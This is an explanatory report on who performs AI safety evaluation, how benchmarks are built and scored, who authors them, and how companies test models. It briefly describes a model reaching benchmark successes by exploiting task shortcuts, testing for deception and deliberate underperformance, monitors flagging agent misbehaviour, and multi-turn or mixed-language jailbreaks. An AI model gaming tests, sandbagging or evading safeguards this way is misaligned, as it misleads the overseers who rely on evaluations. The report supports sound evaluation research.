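# Who does AI safety evaluation, where, and how that shapes which risks are measured

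## What safety evaluation work consists of and who does it

AI safety evaluation is the work of testing AI systems for dangerous abilities, harmful behavior and weak safeguards. A tester might check whether a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) can help a novice grow a pathogen, whether it encourages a suicidal teenager, or whether a filter meant to block such answers works. Companies use the results when they decide how to release a model, and regulators increasingly rely on them too. Evaluators work at AI companies, government institutes, nonprofits, universities and labeling vendors, and some countries have far more of them than others. This may affect which dangers get tested, because the people who choose the tests find it easier to look for dangers they already know.

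### The basic terms

Suppose a team wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, and whether it does so more often in Swahili than in English. The team writes 200 questions in both languages that a worried parent might ask, such as whether a feverish child can have a second dose of paracetamol an hour after the first. It also decides in advance what counts as a dangerous answer. Such a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule is called a benchmark. It is designed so that anyone can put the same questions to a rival company's chatbot, or to next year's version, and compare the scores.

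Red teaming is a looser method in which a tester plays a troublesome user and tries to make the system misbehave, for instance by posing as a nurse who needs to know the maximum dose of a drug, or by switching languages mid-sentence. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the name to American war games during the Cold War, in which some members of the military played the Soviet enemy.

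When a company releases a model, it often publishes a system card, a document that describes the company's testing and the risks it knows of. If the chatbot's maker ran the medical test and reported the score there, that would be a first-party evaluation, because the maker tested its own product. If a university in Nairobi ran the same test, it would be a third-party evaluation. Few readers of a system card repeat the tests. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) observes that people deciding whether to adopt a model commonly rely on the reported results, partly because this requires no computation on their part.

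The terms for this work are not settled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluations" broadly, for any systematic assessment of a system's performance, abilities, weaknesses or effects, before or after release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reserves "audit" for a more demanding assessment, in which outsiders with access to non-public information check a company's claims and practices as well as its models.

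*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) also argues that safety tests differ in kind from tests of ability. GPT-5 beats the much older GPT-2 on knowledge and coherence, but a safety test may rank it lower because GPT-5 could help somebody design a weapon and GPT-2 could not. A person therefore has to decide what counts as harm and build that judgment into the scoring rule.

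### One test from start to finish

The medical test begins with choosing which risk to measure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) advises testers to write down why they are testing, define exactly what they want to measure, and then ask whether their questions measure it. Defining what to measure is harder than it looks, because "dangerous" advice could mean advice that is medically wrong, advice likely to injure, or advice that keeps a parent from going to the hospital, and each definition leads to a different test.

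The choice of which harms to test can be quite personal. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who create or reuse collections of red-teaming prompts. One of them, a doctoral student in the United States, worked mostly with requests for illegal advice because these seemed more severe than fake news about celebrities.

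Next, someone writes the test items or reuses existing ones. Ten of the 22 interviewees reused existing collections, which saves labor and makes results comparable with earlier papers, but also carries over the earlier authors' idea of harm. Reused collections can also be repetitive. One interviewee found that BeaverTails, a popular collection, listed more than 100 harmful actions, many of them rewordings of the same action. Writing new items also requires choosing what to include. A researcher in Israel who was building a set of questions about social stigmas kept only those that seemed reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. For the medical test, translating English questions would not be enough, because a parent in Mombasa may ask about a local brand of medicine or a home remedy that no English question mentions.

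Evaluators then attack the model. Of the interviewees, 19 did this with single messages and only three with longer conversations. One of those three had found that a model that refuses a direct request for bomb-making instructions can provide them over several turns if the user hides the purpose. Another reported that mixing languages within a sentence could get unsafe answers from a model that was safe in each language alone. A bilingual medical test that asked one question at a time, each in a single language, would miss both weaknesses.

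Knowing the second language matters most when labeling the answers. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues report a case in which a researcher asked a model whether using a mobile phone for a long time would affect eyesight. The English reply warned harshly that it would ruin the user's vision, and added that going blind now would spare trouble later. The Chinese reply dismissed the worry and encouraged the user to carry on. A labeler who reads only English would miss the false reassurance in the Chinese reply.

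Human labelers are scarce, however, and there can be a huge number of interactions to grade; one interviewee had helped run a competition that produced more than two million. Many teams therefore use another AI model as the grader. The International Network tells testers to check such a grader against human judgments on a representative sample. Yu and colleagues did this for a trial benchmark on mental-health advice to American teenagers, and their AI grader agreed exactly with an expert on 77 percent of 30 sampled items. With so small a sample, the pattern of disagreements is more informative than the percentage. Most arose where the expert saw a meaning beyond the explicit wording. Such indirect speech varies from language to language, so a grader that does well in English may still be unreliable in Swahili.

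Testers often adjust their prompts to get a model's best performance. The International Network advises them to make these adjustments on different items from those used for the final score, and as a rule of thumb suggests reserving 20 to 30 percent of the items for that score. Of the 200 medical questions, that would be 40 to 60 in each language. With 50 questions, a single answer changes the score by two percentage points.

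Evaluators also have to read what the model did. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test of GPT-5.4 by METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. METR first estimated that the model could complete tasks that take humans about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tasks. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

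The scoring rule can make a problem vanish. Yu and colleagues suggest weighting each failure rate by how often the matter comes up in real use:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence in real use

One Claude model had similar refusal rates for self-harm and hate content, at 97.8 and 95.1 percent, but the weighted figures were roughly 1 and 7 in 100,000 queries. This weighting is a sensible way to estimate total exposure. But if the chatbot in the medical test answered dangerously 2 percent of the time in English and 10 percent in Swahili, and 98 percent of questions were in English and the rest in Swahili, English would account for 1.96 dangerous answers per hundred questions and Swahili for 0.2. A company looking at the total would fix English first, even though a Swahili speaker would be five times as likely to get a dangerous answer to any given question.

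Once the team has a score, it decides what to publish. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* calls for evaluators to state what they are testing for and what sort of user the test represents. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, summarizes the Canadian position as a case for maximum transparency that still withholds test items on biological, chemical or cyber weapons and working methods of attack. Medical questions about fevers pose little such hazard, so the obstacle to openness there would more likely be an employer. Gillespie and colleagues point out that staff who red-team for their own company may be unable to raise concerns publicly without breaking a nondisclosure agreement.

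The last stage is maintenance, which is ongoing. Once the questions are public, they can enter the training data of later models and raise their scores without making them safer, which testers call contamination. When medical guidance changes, somebody must correct the answer key. Eventually every leading model may pass, and the test no longer distinguishes between them. Changing the test, however, means that old scores can't be compared with new ones. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and moved to new testing software, it had to evaluate models again.

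### The groups that do the work

Frontier companies, which build the most capable models, can carry out every stage of evaluation and are the only group that never has to ask for access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, describes a process in which internal teams assess what a model can do and then whether its safeguards are adequate, and outsiders may confirm or supplement the findings. Companies largely decide whether to involve outsiders. OpenAI's framework promises independent testing of dangerous abilities if the company decides a release warrants it, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave that framework 25 percent for third-party replication.

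These companies have money and computing power, but they may lack independence and relevant expertise. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the testing organization Humane Intelligence, complained in a talk reported in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves." Gillespie and colleagues add that employees who red-team may have little linguistic or cultural training, and that their incentives do not reward it. The chatbot's maker could run the medical test on an unreleased model, but might have nobody who can judge the Swahili answers.

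Government institutes mostly choose which risks to test for, run tests and write methods for others to use. The International Network has ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American institutes have tested models before release and found problems that developers then fixed. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* also credits the two institutes with improvements to its systems, including its safeguards against biological misuse. Institutes most need technical staff and early access to models, which companies typically grant through individually negotiated contracts.

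Nonprofits and testing firms specialize. METR measures the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, and Apollo Research looks for deception, including deliberate underperformance on tests. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has given both organizations records of its models' intermediate reasoning, which ordinary customers do not get. Commercial firms sell red teaming to smaller AI companies that cannot afford their own team. Independent testers need an income that does not depend on the companies they test. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, calls the philanthropy that has funded them so far unpredictable and insufficient.

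Universities write many of the public tests. Of 107 red-teaming datasets and repositories that Alvarado Garcia and colleagues identified, 39 came from academia alone, 34 from academics working with industry, 19 from industry alone and 15 from open-source communities. The count covers only public material, so it doesn't measure how much testing companies do in private. University teams have to pay for their queries to commercial models, and they seldom get access to a model before release. Their expertise can also be narrow. All 22 interviewees had a background in computer science, and none had worked with experts from outside the field on red teaming, so such a team might well write a medical test without a doctor's help.

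Regional research communities build tests for the languages and customs of their own area, which fill some of the gaps in evaluation work done elsewhere. One interviewee, a doctoral student in Spain, had run sessions to test models in Spanish and Basque.

Contract workers write attacks and label answers, usually through a vendor or an online platform. In an early Anthropic project, several hundred crowdworkers without special training provoked the chatbot and judged its replies. When a project tests a second language, contract workers may be the only people on it who speak that language. They need clear instructions, fair pay and protection from the effects of reading disturbing material all day. Nondisclosure agreements hide much of this labor, as Zhang, Shaw and colleagues (2024) note in *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming*. Volunteers and ordinary users also red-team, and more than 2,000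 people did so at the DEF CON hacking conference in 2023.

### Four meanings of "where"

Suppose a university in London employs the researchers who wrote a test of a chatbot's medical answers, a foundation in California funds the work, and workers in Nairobi label the answers. Suppose also that the chatbot's maker lets outsiders examine the unreleased model only at an office in San Francisco. The evaluation is British if classified by the researchers' employer, American by the funder's country, and partly Kenyan by the workers' location. It is also American by the place where the model was examined, for a reason unrelated to the grant.

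Evaluators' employers are the easiest detail to count because papers list them, and most measures of how far a few institutions dominate the field start there. Country ratings tend to work in a similar way. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries partly on what evaluation resources they have and whether anyone maintains them, and its top tier requires benchmarks and datasets that people abroad use. On such a scale, a test made in London with labelers in Nairobi would help Britain's rating but not Kenya's, and the paper may not name the labelers.

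A map of workers would correct that, but people do not always apply the norms of the place they live in. Of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, nine were in the United States, eight in Singapore, South Korea or India, two in China, and one each in Israel, Germany and Spain. None was in Africa or Latin America. The researcher in Israel filtered his list of stigmas for American readers, and a foreigner working in South Korea could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because Korean law differed from the law in their home country.

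Where evaluators can work depends on how deep the test goes. Anyone with an internet connection and some money can test a released chatbot from anywhere, and most third-party assessments still rely on public products and public information. Brundage and colleagues propose that companies show some of their most sensitive material only on-site, to part of an auditing team under a strict nondisclosure agreement. This would let auditors see more than they do now, but it would also tie the deepest testing to the few cities where the companies have offices.

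## Who writes the published benchmarks

Several teams have studied who writes published safety tests and related research, mostly by looking at the authors' employers. They agree that American institutions lead but disagree about how far, partly because each team defined safety research differently.

### Authors and their employers

In *SafetyPrompts*, Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2024) reviewed 144 open datasets for testing or improving the safety of language models. They started with 44 datasets they already knew. They then posted the list on a website and asked for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit, which yielded 51 more. They found another 49 through the references in these datasets' papers. The datasets date from June 2018 to December 2024, and all consist of text that anyone can download. Their creators intended 112 of them for evaluation only.

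For 69 of the 144 datasets, every author worked at a university or a nonprofit. Another 45 had authors from both academia and industry, and 30 came from companies alone. Academic or nonprofit researchers therefore contributed to 114 datasets and company researchers to 75. The results are similar in a more recent count of 107 red-teaming collections by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues. Companies working alone produced about 21 percent of each sample, excluding 15 collections from open-source communities in the newer one.

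A company "had a hand in" a paper even if it supplied only one of ten authors. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) instead divides the credit for each paper according to how many authors each institution supplied. By this count, the universities in its sample produced 438 papers on safety and reliability between January 2020 and March 2025, and the companies produced 255, or 37 percent of the total. The companies' share of generative AI research as a whole was lower, at 29 percent. Their safety work concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, and they published little on risks that appear after a model's release.

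Author lists are informative because authors often write the test items themselves. About half of the datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed are handwritten, mostly by the people named on each dataset's paper, who also decided what counts as a harmful request. Author lists are less reliable for newer datasets because more of these reuse older items. Of the 59 datasets published in 2024, 34 took some or all of their items from older ones, compared with 10 of 43 the year before. QHarm, for example, comes entirely from a collection that Anthropic had released, but a count of authors would credit it to the team that repackaged it.

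Stanford University and the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, each had an author on 15 of the 144 datasets. The University of California, Berkeley had 14, the University of Washington and Meta 13 each, and Carnegie Mellon University 12. The next companies after Meta were Anthropic with nine, Microsoft with seven, Google with six and Alibaba with four. These numbers overlap because a dataset with authors at Stanford and Berkeley counts once for each. Of the 156 institutions in the sample, 101 contributed to only one dataset.

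Röttger and colleagues name only four organizations outside the United States among the twenty most prolific: Bocconi University in Milan with 11 datasets, Oxford with five, and the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Tsinghua University in Beijing with four each. Bocconi's high rank may partly reflect the search method, since three of the four reviewers work there and they began with datasets they already knew.

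Even a few company datasets can change what the field works on. Of the 25 datasets published from 2018 to 2021, 14 tested for social bias, most often gender bias. Datasets covering many kinds of harm became prominent in 2022. Röttger and colleagues attribute this change to industry, citing two red-teaming datasets from Anthropic and two datasets from Meta.

Companies don't use most open datasets when they release models. Röttger and colleagues examined the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, in July 2024. The models came from 29 releases, all by companies. Thirteen of the releases reported no safety results, including the one for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's strongest model. Another 13 reported results on at least one open dataset. In total, companies used only 14 of the open datasets, six of them just once. They used TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common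 human falsehoods, most often (eight times), followed by BBQ, a test of social bias (six times).

The five most used datasets all dated from 2020 or 2022, although more than two-thirds of the 144 datasets came out in 2023 or later. Two of the five ask a model to complete a snippet of text, which suited older systems better than chatbots. Companies also often presented TruthfulQA as a test of ability. Anyone who published a new safety dataset in 2024 could therefore expect few companies to report results on it publicly. The models in this count are now old, so it doesn't show which datasets companies prefer today.

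Newer catalogues of benchmarks focus on things other than who wrote them. Solanke (2026), in *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, recorded the languages, scoring rules and upkeep of 195 safety benchmarks. Yu and colleagues, whose work on scoring came up earlier, coded 210 by the risks they cover and how they measure them. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) sorts 40 benchmarks by their main risk, all of them tests of agents (AI systems that use tools, run code or act in some environment). Röttger and colleagues' 144 datasets remain the baseline for authors' employers. That baseline is weak for agents because Röttger and colleagues left out tests of code-writing models and stopped at the end of 2024.

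The catalogues differ on whether the field was growing. Röttger and colleagues found 43 datasets from 2023 and 59 from 2024. In Solanke's catalogue, output peaked at 57 benchmarks in 2023 and fell by 18 percent the next year. Different search methods and definitions of safety can evidently reverse a trend, so small differences between institutions in any one of these samples deserve little weight.

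### Measuring influence

A count of datasets treats an obscure one like a famous one, although attention is very uneven. Solanke puts only seven of 195 benchmarks in the "popular" tier, for tests that have become a community standard or attracted many citations. Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025), in *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, tried to measure influence directly. They used 134 benchmarks from a public registry kept by Evidently AI, a maker of testing software, and gave each benchmark a score:

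a = log(1 + citations) + 0.25 × log(1 + GitHub stars)

GitHub is a website where programmers share code, and users give stars to projects they like or want to find again. Cebrian and colleagues give stars a quarter of the weight of citations because star counts are larger and more volatile. They then divide each benchmark's score equally among its authors' institutions. An institution's benchmark authority is the sum of these shares.

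Suppose a university and a company jointly publish benchmark A, which has 999 citations and 9,999 stars. With base-10 logarithms, A scores 3 + 0.25 × 4 = 4, and each partner gets 2. The university also publishes benchmark B alone. B has 99 citations and 99 stars, so it scores 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5. The university's total is 4.5 and the company's is 2, or 69 and 31 percent of the combined score. A different logarithm base would change the scores but not the percentages.

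Because the score is logarithmic, Benchmark A scores only 1.6 times as high as B, despite having about ten times the citations and a hundred times the stars. An institution therefore gains more from joining many moderately successful benchmarks than from writing one that everybody uses. Dividing the score equally between institutions is also crude. If the company supplied one of A's authors and the university supplied nineteen, each would still get half.

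The Gini coefficient is a standard measure of how unevenly a total is divided. It runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to nearly 1, when one holder out of many has everything. It equals the average difference in authority between two institutions picked at random, allowing the same one to be picked twice, divided by twice the average authority. In the example, the average difference is 1.25 and the average authority is 3.25, so the Gini coefficient is 1.25 / 6.5, or 0.19.

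The Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squared shares. For the university and the company it is 0.69² + 0.31², about 0.57. Squaring gives large shares much more weight than small ones, so one institution with half the total adds 0.25 to the index, while ten institutions with 5 percent each add 0.025 in total.

The two measures can therefore move in opposite directions. Suppose eight other universities jointly publish benchmark C, which gets one citation and two stars. Each receives about 0.05. The HHI falls slightly, to 0.51, because the two big shares have shrunk a little. The Gini coefficient rises from 0.19 to 0.78, because eight of the ten institutions now have almost nothing. A high Gini coefficient can mean that a few institutions dominate, that many minor ones have contributed, or both.

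Cebrian and colleagues report that the United States, China and Britain produced 83 percent of the benchmarks. Of 424 institutions, the top one held about 31 percent of all authority, the second 9.4 percent and the third 8.3 percent. The top ten held more than 60 percent, and the Gini coefficient was 0.89. By comparison, the most prolific maker of AI models accounted for about 17 percent of models. Cebrian and colleagues conclude that influence over testing is more concentrated than model-building. They see some benefit in this concentration, since shared tests make models easier to compare. They also used a simulation to explore how new benchmarks might reduce it.

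### Checking the concentration figures

These results can't all be right. A 31 percent share adds 0.31², or 0.096, to the HHI, and the second and third institutions add another 0.016, so the index must be at least 0.11. But Cebrian and colleagues report 0.042 when they check whether the weight on GitHub stars matters, and 0.020 in the first row of a table of further checks. With an index of 0.042, no institution could hold more than about 20 percent of the authority, and with 0.020, no more than about 14 percent.

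The Gini coefficient has a similar problem. The text gives 0.89 for institutions, but the table of checks uses 0.675 as its baseline. A chart of benchmarks by country shows 0.889, so the number in the text may be the one for countries. A coefficient of 0.675 would still mean a very unequal distribution, though a less extreme one than that described in the paper's abstract.

Judging by the same table, the leading institutions rank highly partly because their benchmarks are older and have had longer to collect citations. When Cebrian and colleagues divided the scores by age, the Gini coefficient fell from 0.675 to 0.578 and three of the top ten institutions dropped out.

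The institution data are also somewhat uncertain. For each paper, Cebrian and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to name each author's main institution and country in the year of publication, rather than copying employers from the paper itself. If the model had no information about an author, it might name a well-known employer, which would exaggerate concentration. Listing one institution under two spellings would understate concentration. The data description says nobody merged such variants, but the limitations list mentions tables for merging the obvious ones.

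About a quarter of the benchmarks lacked structured information on affiliations. When institutions are ranked by their number of links to authors and benchmarks, Google comes first and "Unknown / unlisted" comes seventh, just ahead of the University of Washington. The problem with the HHI does not affect the 83 percent figure for three countries, because that figure does not depend on the authority formula. It does depend on the model's guesses, but a country is presumably easier to guess than an employer.

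Most of the sample has little to do with safety, which is the larger difficulty for this report. Only 13 of the 134 benchmarks explicitly target fairness or bias, and four target toxicity. A few others are safety tests, such as Anthropic's red-teaming dataset. But the most connected benchmarks also include HumanEval, which tests programming, and LegalBench, which tests legal reasoning, so a university could rank high without having written a safety test.

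The safety datasets seem less concentrated in a few institutions. Stanford and the Allen Institute tie for the most in the review by Röttger and colleagues, each appearing on 15 of 144 datasets, or about 10 percent. Their shares would be smaller if they had to split credit with co-authors. An institution could hold 31 percent of the authority over these datasets only if its own were cited far more than the rest, and the logarithm reduces the effect of such differences.

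Authorship seems to be more concentrated among the most popular tests. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) covers 30 benchmarks that had many citations or appeared often in reports on leading models. Researchers from the Allen Institute co-wrote 13 of them (43 percent), and researchers from the University of Washington co-wrote eight. Nearly all of the 30 test knowledge and reasoning, so the Allen Institute's share may reflect its specialty. Still, a developer who picks tests by reputation will get them from a narrower group of authors than one who picks at random from a catalogue.

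Cebrian and colleagues broadly find that a few institutions and countries lead a long tail of others, which fits the other evidence. The 31 percent figure is too unreliable to quote as anyone's share of influence, and even if it were reliable, it would not be a share of safety evaluation.

### Safety papers by country

Benchmarks are only part of safety research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, tracks the field much more broadly. It trained a machine-learning model to identify AI safety articles in a collection of hundreds of millions of academic papers. ETO counts an article for a country if at least one author works at an organization there. It has released three sets of figures: *The state of global AI safety research* for 2017 to 2022, *Still a drop in the bucket* for 2018 to 2023, and the *ai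 safety* page of its online almanac for 2019 to 2024.

| Years covered | US, all articles | China, all articles | US, most-cited tenth | China, most-cited tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

In the latest figures, Germany has 5 percent of all articles, and Britain and India have 4 percent each. The American share has almost halved in two editions, partly because output has grown faster elsewhere. Between 2019 and 2024, output rose by 66 percent in the United States, 365 percent in China and 1,481 percent in India.

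Growth in other countries can't fully explain the decline in the American share. In the second edition, 30 percent of about 45,000 articles, or roughly 13,500, had an American author. The third edition has only 11,829 such articles, although it only drops 2018 and adds 2024. American output was growing, so the swap should have raised the total. Either the collection or the classifier must have changed, or more articles lacked information about their authors' countries. ETO warns that its numbers are estimates, and the decline is best read as a rough indication of direction.

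The shares of the ten leading countries in the latest edition add up to 57 percent, and that total counts an article more than once if it has authors in more than one of them. At least two-fifths of the articles therefore come from countries outside the top ten or have no recorded country.

ETO also defines safety very broadly, including, for example, explainable machine learning and attacks that corrupt a model's training data. The German engineering company Robert Bosch is among the ten companies with the most safety articles, while Anthropic and OpenAI are not. Tsinghua University has 588 articles, second only to Carnegie Mellon, and the largest number of highly cited ones. Tsinghua had four datasets in the review of open datasets. Chinese researchers clearly do a great deal of work that ETO classes as safety, but these figures can't show how much of it consists of tests that others use.

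### Who works with whom

Data on employers and countries show little about whether the people who write the tests talk to one another. *What holds AI safety together?*, an online post by social science PhD students, maps co-authorship across 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. Two people are linked if they wrote a paper together. Each link from a paper with n authors has a weight of 1/√(n − 1), so the weight is 1 if the paper has two authors and one-third if it has ten.

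More than 95 percent of the authors belong to a single connected network. Fewer than 10 percent have several affiliations across the papers, but they make up over 60 percent of the top quarter by betweenness, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest path between two others. Most of them moved between employers in mid-career, often from a university to a company or the reverse.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers in the sample, but elite universities ranked well above them on a measure that rewards links to other well-connected institutions. The companies' researchers write mostly with colleagues at their own company. If they also develop tests this way, an idea about what to measure could spread quickly inside a company but reach outsiders mainly when someone changes jobs.

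The choice of papers weakens this finding. The students wanted the papers that practitioners regard as the canon, so they assembled the set by hand, starting from landmark papers and following discussions on X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, then checked it against four expert reading lists. Commenters objected that 200 papers was too few and that work from research fellowships was probably missing. One such program, MATS, has contributed to about 185 papers alone. Fellows may also list their university as their affiliation for work done elsewhere, which would make universities look more central than they are. The students accepted that this could be a problem and plan to compare their results with a larger collection.

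In a larger study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) report that 83 percent of collaborations were within either safety or ethics research. They started with 102,329 papers from major AI conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 on safety (topics such as deceptive AI and loss of control) or ethics (topics such as fairness and accountability). Five percent of the papers supplied more than 85 percent of the connections between the two fields.

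The overall rate of 83 percent is higher than the rate for either safety researchers (73.5 percent) or ethics researchers (68.2 percent) because a link between the camps counts against each camp separately, but only once in the total. The labels are also less clear-cut than the split suggests, since 51 percent of the authors in the network have published on both subjects, although one paper that matched keywords from both lists would be enough to put an author in that group.

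Roytburg and Miller also left out authors with only one paper, 78 percent of the total, and preprints, which are papers posted online before formal review. Both choices are reasonable for studying lasting collaborations but work badly for studying benchmarks. Of the 144 open safety datasets, 32 came with only a preprint or a blog post. If Anthropic released an influential dataset that way, it would not appear in the network.

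### Research on bias

Tests for bias have been part of the field from the start, and *Whose fairness?* (Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) examined who writes about bias. The 692 publications it covers, nearly all from 2015 onward, include definitions of fairness and methods for reducing bias as well as benchmarks. Of these, 48.7 percent had a first author in the United States. In most of computing, the first author has usually done the most work, so this is a stricter test of leadership than ETO's, which requires only one author from a country.

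The American lead was largest in general work on fairness, where researchers in the United States were first authors of 58.3 percent of papers, and smaller in health, at 45.2 percent. Researchers in China led 17.2 percent of the papers on language models but hardly any of the general work. Shrestha and colleagues think it matters who leads the general work, because the other areas borrow their definitions and benchmarks from it. Their data show where those definitions come from, but they acknowledge that the data can't settle whether the definitions fail elsewhere.

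Across the 52 countries with a first author, the Gini coefficient was 0.784. Counting the 140 or so countries with no papers as zeros would raise it to about 0.94. Which figure to use depends on whether the question is about inequality among participating countries or across the whole world.

For institutions, the coefficient was 0.589 counting everyone on a paper and 0.387 counting only first authors. The two differ partly because company researchers often joined university-led projects. Among the leading institutions in general fairness research, Google had 18.6 percent of all author contributions but only 9.6 percent of first authors, while Carnegie Mellon led with 15.8 percent of first authors. Part of the difference is also arithmetic, since every paper has just one first author and many institutions supplied only one or two.

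Comparing 0.589 with the 0.675 of Cebrian and colleagues shows very little about whether bias research is more open than benchmark writing. One figure is based on counts of people's affiliations and the other on summed logarithms of citations and stars, and each includes its own tail of minor institutions.

### Work that the counts miss

All of these teams searched mainly in English. ETO's *Research Almanac* covers English-language research, so it leaves out papers that appear only in Chinese. Shrestha and colleagues used English search terms in databases that favor North American and European journals, and say they can't tell a real shortage of research from poor coverage. They expect better coverage to narrow the imbalance without reversing it. Cebrian and colleagues likewise think their registry favors well-documented projects that began in English.

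How much this matters depends on how much work is missing. In ETO's latest figures, the United States leads China by about 5,000 articles over six years. The two countries would be level if Chinese researchers had published another 5,000 safety articles only in Chinese, equal to about three-quarters of their present count. The gap in open datasets is wider. Röttger and colleagues found ten datasets solely in Chinese, but their search relied on suggestions from Twitter and Reddit, both of which China blocks, and on references in papers mostly in English.

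The other big omission is unpublished testing by companies, because these samples include only tests with a paper, a public download or both. In 2024, 11 of the 16 model releases that reported any safety results relied at least partly on data that the company kept private. Nobody can count who wrote those datasets, so the count of 30 open datasets written solely by companies must understate how many tests companies write.

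Adding company tests would probably raise the American share, since most frontier companies are American, while adding work in Chinese would lower it. Chinese companies have private tests too. Alibaba reported safety results for Qwen 2 only on undisclosed data, as did Meta for Llama 3 and Microsoft for Phi 3, so there is no author list showing who wrote those safety questions.

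## Testing inside the AI companies

Companies describe some of their unpublished tests in system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on September 1, reports that the company ran most of the evaluations in-house. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable. Mythos is more willing to help with biology and hacking, and Anthropic offers it only to people and organizations it has vetted.

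### From training to release

Testing starts before the model is finished. Anthropic's evaluators examine several snapshots, copies of the model saved at different points in training. Some are "helpful-only" versions without the usual safeguards. A model that refuses to discuss viruses will do badly on a virology test even if it could answer the questions, so the helpful-only version gives a better idea of what someone could get from the model by getting around its refusals.

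The most serious judgments concern catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use one. It reaches CB-2 if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few leading specialists needed to develop a new one.

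Anthropic used several kinds of evidence to assess Mythos 5.1. Experts tried to plan attacks with the model's help, then rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook) to 4 (rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's). The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. On an automated virology test that includes images, the model scored 58 percent, while human experts averaged 22 percent.

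In another exercise, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled at using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 might have reached CB-1 and applied the matching safeguards. It decided that the model had not reached CB-2, because the model had few original ideas and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. The crop exercise does not settle whether the model reached CB-2. Generalists nearly matched specialists, which might suggest that it had, but the specialists were not world leaders and there were only five teams. Anthropic weighed this mixed evidence itself. It also sets the risk ratings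 and makes the launch decisions, drawing partly on outside evaluators' findings.

OpenAI also tests models before its own employees can use them freely. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* divides the company's precautions into containing models during research, testing their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) when employees start using them, and guarding against misuse after release. OpenAI tightened its rules for internal use with GPT-6 Astra, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems without step-by-step guidance. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), alignment tests could block the model's internal use, and OpenAI restricted its use for a period before most employees could have it as a coding agent.

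Many of OpenAI's tests are based on how people use its products. One set of conversations represents difficult cases from real use, chosen because existing models handled them badly, so its failure rates don't show how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, and its monitors flagged serious misbehavior by Astra about half as often as by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

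Other AI models do much of the red teaming by searching for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. In one test the attacker can keep trying, and the model passes only if it withstands every attempt. A model with an independent 99 percent chance of resisting each attempt would withstand 100 attempts only 37 percent of the time. Few outside testers could afford the automated searches OpenAI ran before releasing GPT-5.6 widely. OpenAI spent more than 700,000 hours of computing looking for jailbreaks that work on many different requests, equivalent to running one Nvidia A100 chip for 80 years.

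### When outside experts come in

Outside evaluators usually get a few weeks of access at most. METR (2026) had ten business days with Mythos 5.1 to study whether the model could speed up or automate AI research. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of a team that tracks AI's contribution to the company's research.

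Outsiders may not see the final version of a model. METR (2026) recorded its observations of the next model, Mythos 5.2, on September 23, nearly seven weeks before publishing them. In another report, METR calls the snapshot it tested "Model 3 Early."

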